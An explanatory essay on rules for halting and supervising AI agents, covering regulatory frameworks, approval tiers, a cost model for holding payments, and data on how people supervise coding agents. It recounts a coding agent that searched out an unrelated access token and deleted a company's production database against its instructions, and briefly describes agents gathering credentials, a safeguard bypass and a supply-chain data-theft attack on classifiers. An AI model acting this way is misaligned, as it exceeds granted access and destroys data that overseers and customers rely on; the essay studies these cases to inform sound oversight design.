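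IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to define the points at which an agent must wait for approval. Its examples include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, which, taken literally, would require approval for every invoice, more than a supervisor could properly check. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything is impractical at scale, and elsewhere gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The company would still have to choose that amount, and a forged invoice could fall below it.

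IMDA advises that the system deny an action by default if the action needs approval and the agent's supervisors are unreachable, or if it is a new kind of action for which nobody has written an approval policy. IMDA also prefers limits built into the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt, because an agent may ignore or "forget" an instruction. For the invoice company, this means taking away the agent's permission to edit suppliers' bank details rather than telling it not to edit them.

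IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance how to respond to each type of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review. A serious one may require a temporary halt until a person can assess what happened, and a catastrophic failure may require termination and a switch to a fallback. Possible triggers include an attempt at unauthorised access and too many calls to the same tool within a set time. IMDA does not say what the person assessing a halted agent must find before restarting it, or whether that person needs anyone's permission.

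The May version added ways to check whether human oversight is working. An organisation can measure how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving everything without thinking.

A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent is good. If ten invoices in a thousand are bad, a perfect supervisor rejects 1% of all invoices, and so does a supervisor who rejects ten at random. The rate means little unless the company knows which invoices were bad.

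### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini published *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook with a template for a written authorisation. The template is called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. Each profile covers one agent system in one workflow, so the invoice company would need a second profile if it also used its agent to chase customers for late payments. The seven sections cover the agent's purpose, its setting, its authority, the technical controls, test results, monitoring and sign-offs.

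The authority section includes a register of actions with serious consequences, which leaves much less room for interpretation than a general promise of supervision. For each action, the company records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check must come first, who approves it and where to take a disagreement. An entry for the invoice agent might read: "If a supplier's bank account changed this week, hold the payment until a member of staff has phoned the supplier, because we may not get the money back. Any member of the accounts staff may approve the payment. Disputes go to the treasurer."

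Every live agent must have a named on-call owner, who supervises it, intervenes when it crosses a boundary and coordinates the response to incidents. A separate risk owner approves the agent's authority. The organisation should decide in advance what happens if the two owners disagree. Before launch, the organisation must test that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely, and people must rehearse the escalation paths.

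The playbook does not make it entirely clear who may halt an agent. In one list, human supervisors step in when the agent reaches a boundary. In another, the on-call owner is accountable for intervening, while supervisors handle approvals and report problems. A supervisor could easily think her job is to report a fault while the owner expects her to stop the agent.

The World Economic Forum's playbook says organisations should immediately contain and investigate an agent that shows certain warning signs, such as accumulating credentials or trying to influence what its supervisors see. Organisations set their own thresholds for ordinary errors. An incident should also trigger a new authorisation, with the approvals recorded, but the playbook does not explicitly require the agent to stay off in the meantime. A company could add that requirement in one sentence: "After any halt, the agent stays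 off until the risk owner has signed a new authorisation."

Organisations may choose how much detail to include, depending on the risk. This is sensible for a small experiment, but it also lets a company fill in all seven sections while committing to very little.

### Rules that companies have set for their own agents

IMDA's update includes case studies of companies that deploy agents. The accounts come from the companies, and some of them sell the product they describe, so the case studies are better evidence of what the rules require than of how well the rules work.

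Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix first. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

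Dayos believes that errors in the first group do no lasting damage because they are all reversible. That seems doubtful for access requests, which are in this group. A company can revoke access it gave to the wrong person, but that person may already have read the files.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has a payroll agent that does work similar to paying invoices. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so an attacker can't trick it into revealing them.

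The authorisation covers only one payroll cycle, so the agent stops unless the director decides it should continue, whereas agents usually run until somebody objects. The invoice company could similarly have the treasurer authorise payments each morning, up to a fixed total and only to suppliers on a list. A ceiling would not catch a correct amount sent to the wrong account, so Terminal 3 also needs its separate check of account details.

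Tencent's approval rules for CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use, depend on the type of action. The agent may read files freely. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software can ask for approval again. Users and organisations may relax the defaults for low-risk projects. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help people understand what they are approving but is not an independent check.

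Many software vendors now build agents into their products. The pharmaceutical company MSD, which rents such agents, by default restricts each one to its vendor's own platform. An agent in a human resources product, for example, could not access the finance system. A company can impose this limit even if the vendor offers few settings for the agent itself.

None of these accounts covers who may halt the whole agent, or what must happen after a fault before it may run again. The case studies are short, and the companies may have fuller, unpublished rules.

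### How the documents compare

The EU, NIST, FINRA, Singapore and the World Economic Forum give these answers to the main questions about halting an agent.

| Document | Who may halt? | On what evidence? | How? | When may it restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The deployer must suspend use. Its overseers need "authority". | Reason to think that use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Stop button or similar, leading to a safe state | No answer |
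| NIST's 2023 framework | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Results inconsistent with intended use | Some means of disengaging or deactivating the system | No condition |
| FINRA | Left to the firm | Left to the firm | Firms may consider controls that restrict the agent | No answer |
| IMDA | A human reviewer or supervisor, with no role specified | Alerts that the organisation defines, such as attempted unauthorised access | Temporary halt, or termination in a catastrophe | After a person has assessed it, with no standard to meet |
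| World Economic Forum | The on-call owner, and perhaps supervisors | Crossed boundaries and listed warning signs | Tested pause, loss of access or safe shutdown | Incidents trigger a new authorisation, but the agent need not clearly stay off until then |

The AI Act will be the only binding law on stopping an agent, and it will cover only high-risk systems. FINRA's existing supervision rules bind brokerages, but its suggestions about agents add no new duties. The two voluntary documents about agents give the fullest guidance.

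### A survey of forty instruments

The gaps extend beyond these five. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

Without coordination, the invoice company's IT team might disconnect the agent from the bank while the agent keeps emailing suppliers that their money is on its way. If nobody preserves the logs, the company may never learn which payments were wrong. And without a restart condition, the company may let pressure from the backlog determine when it restarts the agent.

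Perez finds no general federal law in the United States on stopping AI. State laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Perez considers the term "kill switch" misleading because a switch is only one part of stopping a system.

An episode in June 2026 shows how a restart can work when someone sets conditions for it. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez notes that current rules almost entirely omit this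 kind of gradual, evidence-based reopening.

The order came three days after Fable 5's public release, so few companies can have depended on the model. But a deployer whose agent runs on someone else's model can lose access to it for weeks, regardless of the deployer's own rules on halts.

Perez also looked at how often people stop AI systems that cause harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 incidents, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. The true share may be lower, since an incident that someone stops early is less likely to reach a public record.

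Perez examined what was missing in incidents where a stop was possible but did not happen. For economic, informational and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority, and for agents it was mostly the technical capacity to stop them. A rule that allows a supervisor to halt payments will not help if the payment system has no control she can use.

### Whether the law should fill in the details

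Organisations use agents for very different work, which is a good reason to let deployers write their own rules. Lawmakers could not set one threshold for both a stationery order and a hospital's electricity bill. FINRA similarly suggests that supervision may have to suit each type of agent.

Legislation is also slow. IMDA revised its framework within four months, while the EU took about eight, from November 2025 to July 2026, to agree an amendment that in practice mainly postponed rules it had already passed. The original Act predates the widespread use of agents, and a more detailed version might have fitted them even worse. Detailed rules are also hardest on small companies, which have fewer people to carry them out.

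Vague requirements are easy to meet without changing anything, as was true of the US military's "positive human control". Deployers also have a reason to avoid halts, because a needless halt immediately costs them money, while many of the agent's mistakes harm other people, such as a job applicant who never learns why she was rejected. On the developer side, Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's influence over the AI Act's technical standards will dilute the limits on agents.

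A deployer also cannot control every part of a stop. A model provider, a cloud company and a bank may each be able to halt part of an agent's activity, but if only one does so, the rest may keep running. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would add emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on, access to evidence for public authorities and independent evaluators, and safeguards for when a stop fails.

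Flexibility makes sense for details such as thresholds, because no legislator could know whether two changed bank accounts in a day are suspicious at a particular company. But every company should still have to decide who may stop its agent and when the agent may restart. A law could require every deployer of an agent that can do serious harm to answer such questions in writing and to test the halt, while leaving the answers to the deployer. For a small company, the document might be a page long.

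Some companies would copy their answers from a template. An inspector could check for this by asking the supervisor on duty to stop test payments to changed accounts and timing how long it takes.

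## Deciding which actions wait for approval and how much doubt justifies stopping one

A company that wants to write down its own thresholds still has to work out what they should be. The invoice company's supervisor cannot properly check 1,000 payments a day, so the company must decide which of the agent's actions wait for a person's approval. It must also decide how suspicious a payment has to look to justify delaying it.

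### Three tiers of action

A deployer can sort an agent's possible actions into three tiers. Some wait for approval. Others go ahead while someone watches and can step in. The rest go ahead freely, and someone later checks a random sample.

The right tier depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time people have to intervene before the harm is final.

Anthropic combined size and reversibility into one score when it graded the harm done in sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. On its scale of 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a business's live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A deployer should probably record the two separately, because a small harm can be permanent and a large one easy to undo. A $30 payment to the wrong account may be gone for good, but it hardly needs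 approval. If the agent wrongly blocked every supplier in the ledger, the mistake would be serious, but someone could reverse it in minutes.

The time available matters most for the middle tier, because watching works only if people can notice a harm and act before it becomes final. If a supervisor checks her screen every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to block a payment, she can stop one that goes out after an hour but not one that goes out immediately, even if the company claims in its policy that she is watching closely.

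| Tier | What belongs in it | Examples for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | Serious harm that nobody could stop or undo in time | Paying a large sum to a bank account that changed this week |
| Run but be watched | Serious harm that someone could stop or undo in time | Large payments to long-standing accounts, sent after a one-hour delay |
| Run and be sampled | Minor harm, or harm that is easy to correct | Matching invoices to purchase orders, small repeat payments |

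A deployer can move an action to a different tier by changing the action itself, as with the one-hour delay in the table. Without that delay, large payments to long-standing accounts would either need an approval gate or go out unsupervised.

A deployer should sort what the agent's passwords and permissions allow it to do, which may be far more than anyone asks of it.

### What a missing gate cost PocketOS

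PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

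1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a login problem.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data.
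4. The agent sent a single command. Railway's system carried it out without asking anyone to confirm.
5. The volume contained the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. The latest backup Crane could use was three months old. He spent the day helping customers rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, after what Leib (2026) describes in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* as 30 hours of chaos.

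Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway's servers deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway had therefore already recognised that deletion needed a safeguard, but had built it only into the route people normally used.

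Crane says the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Nothing outside the model enforced those instructions. He wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a reply to a text message, which would put them behind an approval gate. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, which puts deletion in the middle tier.

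The delay would probably have been enough in this case, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It would not help a company that discovered the loss after a three-day weekend. A gate, by contrast, works only if someone reads the request before agreeing to it. Companies delete production databases so rarely that they can use both without much inconvenience.

Crane says Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious. Either way, PocketOS did not know what its token could do. The invoice company should list every credential its agent could reach and what each one permits, including those nobody meant the agent to use.

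### When a hold is worth its cost

Gates on rare, destructive actions are easy to justify. Payments are harder, because there are so many and nearly all of them are correct. To decide whether to hold a payment for review, the company needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the payment is wrong
- *h*, the share of wrong payments that the reviewer corrects
- *L*, the loss if a wrong payment goes out
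- *C*, the cost of needlessly delaying a correct payment
- *k*, the cost of the review itself

If the company lets the payment go, its expected loss is *p·L*. If it holds the payment, it always pays *k*. It also pays *C* if the payment was correct, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. And it still loses *L* if the payment was wrong and the reviewer missed the error, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *h*). Holding is therefore cheaper when

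*p·L* > *p*(1 − *h*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C* + *k*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *h*)*L* from both sides gives the rule:

***p·h·L* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *k***

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs on average. Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the company should hold a payment:

*p* > (*C* + *k*) / (*h·L* + *C*)

Suppose a wrong payment loses the invoice company $40,000, a needless delay costs $100, a review costs $25 and the supervisor corrects 80% of the errors she reviews. The threshold is then $125 divided by $32,100, or about 0.39%. The supervisor should hold any payment with more than about a 1 in 257 chance of being wrong.

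Most people would expect to need much more doubt than this. If she is 99% sure that a payment is correct, she should still hold it, because the review costs about $124 and prevents an average loss of $320. A supervisor who holds only the payments she thinks are probably wrong will let through many that she should have held.

### Why the company should not review everything

Now suppose that one payment in 1,000 is wrong. With no other information, each payment has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which is below the threshold. If the company reviews them all anyway, it prevents an average of $32,000 in losses each day. But the reviews cost $25,000 and the delays to the 999 correct payments cost $99,900, so the company ends up about $92,900 a day worse off than if it had reviewed nothing.

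The company needs a warning sign that separates suspicious payments from the rest. Suppose it has one that catches 90% of wrong payments and also flags 5% of correct ones. On an average day, the sign flags 0.9 wrong payments and about 50 correct ones, so about 98% of the holds are needless. But a flagged payment has a 1.8% chance of being wrong, well above the threshold, compared with about 0.01% for an unflagged payment. Reviewing the flagged payments costs about $6,300 a day and prevents $28,800 in losses, for a net gain of about $22,500.

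The number of needless halts doesn't show whether the sign is worth keeping unless the value of the errors it caught is also known. A manager who looked only at the 98% might conclude the sign was useless and switch it off.

If the sign and the other costs stay the same, a flagged payment is worth holding only if a mistake would lose more than about $8,700. The company could let smaller flagged payments go out and check a sample of them afterwards. But a forger who learned of the limit could send ten invoices for $8,000 each, so the company should apply the limit to the total going to each bank account, not to each invoice.

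### The reviewer's time and attention

The rule treats each payment separately, as though a reviewer were always free. If each review takes 15 minutes, 51 reviews take 12.7 hours. One supervisor can do 32 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog would grow by about 19 payments a day and reach about 94 by the end of the week. Payments would then wait for days, which would raise the cost of a delay well above $100.

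If she rushes to keep up, approving payments without reading them properly, she might correct only 20% of errors. The threshold for holding a payment would then rise to about 1.5%, and the flagged payments, with an error rate of 1.8%, would barely be worth holding. If she corrects fewer than about 17% of errors, the company would do better to let all the flagged payments through without review.

| What the company reviews | Share of errors the reviewer corrects | Reviews per day | Gain or loss per day, compared with no reviews |
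|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 80% | 1,000 | −$92,900 |
| Payments flagged by the original sign | 80% | 51 | +$22,500 |
| Payments flagged by the original sign, in a rush | 20% | 51 | +$900 |
| Payments flagged by a stricter sign | 80% | 21 | +$23,100 |

The stricter sign in the last row catches only 80% of wrong payments but flags just 2% of correct ones. It gains slightly more money than the original sign and needs 5.2 hours of reviews, so the supervisor has time to make each phone call. A deployer should first work out how many careful reviews its staff can do in a day, then choose warning signs that flag no more actions than that.

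### Whether a person should do the checking at all

The calculation belongs to an older line of work. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) propose giving the job of detecting failures to either a person or a machine, whichever has the better expected value. Working that out requires knowing how often each one misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how good or bad the results of right and wrong decisions would be.

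The holding rule applies the same logic to the narrower choice of whether to have a person review one action. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the reviewer never rejects a correct payment. If she sometimes does, the company should add the cost of those mistakes to the right side.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's broader comparison suggests another option for the invoice company. Software could refuse every flagged payment without review. Tired reviewers would no longer approve forgeries, so the original sign would prevent $36,000 in losses a day instead of $28,800. But about 50 honest suppliers a day would go unpaid until they complained. Automatic refusal beats careful human review only if each wrongful refusal costs less than about $270, and the cost could easily be higher for a supplier the company depends on.

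### Finding the figures, and what to do without them

All the numbers in the example are invented. A company whose agent lost $40,000 a day would fix the agent before designing a review process. A deployer can get most of the real figures from its own records and a few tests.

- **Chance of error.** Staff can carefully check a random sample of past payments against suppliers' files and contracts. They should count errors separately for flagged and unflagged payments.
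- **Share of errors corrected.** The company can slip fake bad invoices into the review queue and count how many the supervisor stops. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands used this method.
- **Loss.** The finance team can start with the amount of the payment and subtract what the bank usually recovers.
- **Cost of delay.** This includes late fees, lost discounts and time spent answering suppliers.
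- **Cost of review.** In the example, $25 for 15 minutes assumes that an hour of the supervisor's time costs $100.

A company that doesn't know the error rate can calculate the threshold first, then ask whether the true rate could plausibly be higher. Few people know whether 0.2% or 0.5% of payments to new suppliers are wrong, but a manager may be confident that more than one in 257 letters announcing new bank details is forged, which is enough to justify a hold. She can also check whether a different guess would change the decision. If a needless delay costs $200 rather than $100, the threshold rises from 0.39% to 0.70%, so a payment with a 2% chance of being wrong should be held either way.

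When the company cannot make even a rough guess, it can hold every action of that type for review during a trial period and record what reviewers find. The trial may lose money, but it produces the missing figures.

The method works less well for catastrophes. Suppose one kind of mistake would cost the company $50 million and bankrupt it. At the same cost of review and delay, the threshold falls to about 1 in 320,000. To be reasonably sure the agent's error rate was below that, the company would need almost a million payments in a row without such a mistake, which would take nearly four years. No manager's guess is accurate at that scale either, and a small change in the guess would reverse the answer.

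An expected value also treats one ruinous loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total. This makes sense for a company that can absorb bad days and recover on good ones, but not when a single loss could bankrupt it. Mistakes may also happen in clusters. A forger who finds a letter that fools the agent can use it for 50 suppliers in one morning, so the loss from a single weakness may be far larger than any one payment.

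In such cases, limiting the possible loss is safer than estimating its probability. The invoice company could cap the total the agent can send in a day, require two people to approve anything above the cap, or remove the agent's access to the company's reserve account.

### How people supervise agents in practice

The best data on how people supervise agents comes from coding tools, which can ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

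The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read them. The figure doesn't show that they are catching dangerous plans, because they may just want a different design. Users see a plan once, at a natural pause, and it covers choices they can have an opinion about. The invoice supervisor might similarly pay more attention to one list each morning of the day's changed bank accounts than to requests that interrupt her every few minutes.

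Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and some of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Experienced users are more willing to let the agent run. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, which would mean that experienced users have moved the agent from the first tier to the second but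 are still watching it. We can't tell from the data whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Since then, software has taken over much of the checking. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode a classifier, a separate automated check, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

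Cursor has a similar feature. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode. In both products, software now selects the small share of the agent's actions that people see.

### Whether approval gates still work at scale

Anthropic argues that its classifier is safer than a typical user who approves commands one at a time. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed.

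Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The test is incomplete by Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side missed, but not how many safe commands each side wrongly blocked. A classifier that blocked every command would miss none of the dangerous ones. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Users can tolerate that rate, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

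The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but he objects to trusting the classifier instead. It missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He describes an attack he doubts any classifier could stop, in which the instructions for a software package include a step to download some files before running a test, and the download tool secretly steals the user's data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

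Outside tests of auto mode have had mixed results. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of 128 scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Those scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had permitted, which probably explains much of the difference. They may also be closer to what happened at PocketOS, where the agent had a real task and took a harmful shortcut.

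The two sides are closer than they first appear, since neither believes a person can usefully approve every action. Willison does not defend the old approvals, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

It is less clear how well people judge actions when they are rarely asked to approve one. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught only 6 of those, or about 5%. This suggests that a person adds almost nothing to a good automated check when dangerous commands are mixed into a stream of routine ones, as they were in the test. The test did not measure how well a supervisor does with three requests a day, each with a reason for the hold and something specific to check. She may do better because she has time, or worse because she has come to trust the software that handles the rest.

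The invoice company can measure this by putting fake invoices in her queue. Until it has the results, it should use software to select payments for review, keep requiring human approval for the few whose loss would be large and permanent, and limit what the agent can access in case both fail.

### Loosening control by stages

A company that begins by holding every action for approval needs a way to stop holding some of them. Utah's government is trying one in medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched an AI system there that can issue a first prescription for acne without a doctor's appointment. The system analyses photographs of the patient's face and a medical history, and can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

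Oversight loosens in three stages, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports:

| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After 500 | Reviews a weekly sample |

In the second stage, a doctor can no longer stop a bad prescription but can still contact the patient. That risk is reasonable for an acne cream but not for a $40,000 payment, because a thief may have moved the money by the time anyone reviews the transaction.

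Moving on should depend on more than the number of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a medical AI tool in the state's programme ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it. A tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. The office also requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. Its 2026 agreement with Nolla lasts 12 months and makes the safeguards in the company's proposal binding.

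An earlier Utah pilot shows why the cases need to be of the same kind. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Under the original plan, doctors would check the first 250 cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Almost all of the first 250 cases could have involved common drugs, and the system could then have renewed rare ones with little scrutiny. Utah has since changed the rule to require 250 cases for each group of medications. The invoice company should likewise count payments to new suppliers separately from repeat payments to old ones.

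Doctronic's results also show how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system was wrong. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. A second doctor reviewed any renewal the first did not approve, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Counting every initial disagreement as an error would have greatly overstated the system's error rate. However, the sample was small, and the doctors reported the data themselves.

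Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, News From The States reported. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, but doctors were still approving every renewal. That record can't show how safe the system would be without the doctors unless someone also counts the errors they caught.

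A system that makes no mistakes in its first 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%. After 500 flawless cases, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. To be 95% confident that the error rate for some type of payment was below the 0.39% threshold, the invoice company would need about 770 payments of that type in a row without an error. It would make that many repeat payments within a day, but if only five suppliers a day change their bank accounts, reaching 770 of those cases would take more than seven months.

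The company might therefore write: "A person approves every payment to a changed bank account until 770 in a row have been correct. From then on, the agent may send these payments after a one-hour delay, and the treasurer checks 20 a week against the suppliers' files. If the treasurer finds a wrong payment, or the developer replaces the model, approval is required again and the count restarts at zero."

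## Writing triggers that supervisors can apply, with lessons from clinical alerts

Under the holding rule, the invoice company should hold a $40,000 payment if the chance that it is wrong is more than about 1 in 257. A supervisor can't tell that chance by looking at an invoice, so the company has to work out beforehand which visible signs indicate that much risk, such as a bank account that changed this week, and write them down as triggers.

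A rule like "escalate unusual payments" is too vague. Two careful supervisors could both follow it and hold entirely different invoices, and nobody could show afterwards that either had broken it.

### What makes a trigger usable

A usable trigger is something the supervisor can observe without trusting the agent's own account. It also has a threshold, a required action and a time limit.

| Condition | Too vague | Usable |
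|---|---|---|
| Observable without the agent's account | "The agent is unsure about the supplier" | "The account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier's file" |
| Threshold | "Many changes in a short time" | "Two or more changed accounts in a day" |
| Named act | "Escalate" | "Block payments to those accounts in the bank portal" |
| Time limit | "Promptly" | "Within ten minutes" |

The sample rule required staff to block changed bank accounts once two had changed in a day. It met only three of these conditions. It had no time limit, so a supervisor could have followed it by blocking the accounts after lunch, when the money had already gone.

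Observing the agent independently is often the hardest condition to meet, because the agent is the easiest source of information about its own work. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the agent decide when to involve a person. The agent would check each important action against written rules, then proceed, correct itself or escalate. The paper reports good results from case studies, but acknowledges that a model may judge the same case differently from one run to the next and that an attacker can manipulate its judgement. For example, a forger could print a line on an invoice stating that the treasurer had already confirmed the new account. The company can still let the agent add a hold when it is unsure, as long as the agent can never clear one.

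*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests combining fixed rules with a language model that assesses ambiguous cases. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not test it. At the invoice company, a fixed rule could compare account numbers, and a separate model could look for threats in suppliers' emails, because threats are hard to define with a formula.

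Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest replacing words such as "complex" and "unusual" with the specific fact that somebody has to find out. In their example, "complex cases go to a human" becomes a rule to escalate when the type of help a customer needs cannot be determined reliably. The new rule is better because the person knows what question to answer. But it still has no threshold, and if the agent decides what counts as reliable, the trigger depends on the agent's own account.

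### Triggers that oblige and triggers that permit

A mandatory trigger requires the supervisor to act. It suits dangers that the company already understands and can recognise from a few facts, especially when a needless hold does little harm. The supervisor doesn't have to weigh the evidence while she is tired, hurried or impressed by the agent's long run of correct payments.

A discretionary trigger lets a supervisor act on her own judgement. It covers problems nobody thought to list, such as an invoice with the right account and amount but an oddly blurred logo. A company could write, "If a payment worries you for any reason, you may hold it until 4 p.m. while you check." This rule leaves the condition open but specifies the act and the time limit. Without it, a supervisor might assume that she may hold only payments that meet a listed condition.

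Discretion is a weak defence on its own, because people become less vigilant when a system usually works. But a company can't make every trigger mandatory. The invoice supervisor can do only 32 careful reviews a day, and each mandatory trigger uses some of them. Hospitals have faced the same trade-off for decades, and researchers have studied the results closely.

### How often clinicians dismiss medication alerts

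When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. This kind of software is called clinical decision support. In this research, to "override" an alert means to dismiss the warning and go ahead with the order. The nearest equivalent at the invoice company is a supervisor releasing a payment despite a warning.

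*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, compared samples of these overrides with patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

These ranges are wide partly because the alerts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden* describes a study at a 793-bed teaching hospital in which about 60% of all overrides were appropriate. For alerts that suggested a different drug because of a patient's weak kidneys, 2.2% of overrides were appropriate.

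Override rates alone can therefore mislead a hospital, because a high rate can mean either that most alerts are minor or that clinicians are dismissing alerts they should follow. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the warnings are minor. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, clinicians overrode 78.2% of kidney-related alerts, but reviewers found only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. If the samples are representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 14% of all intensive care alerts and about 55% of all kidney alerts, even though they overrode the intensive care alerts more often.

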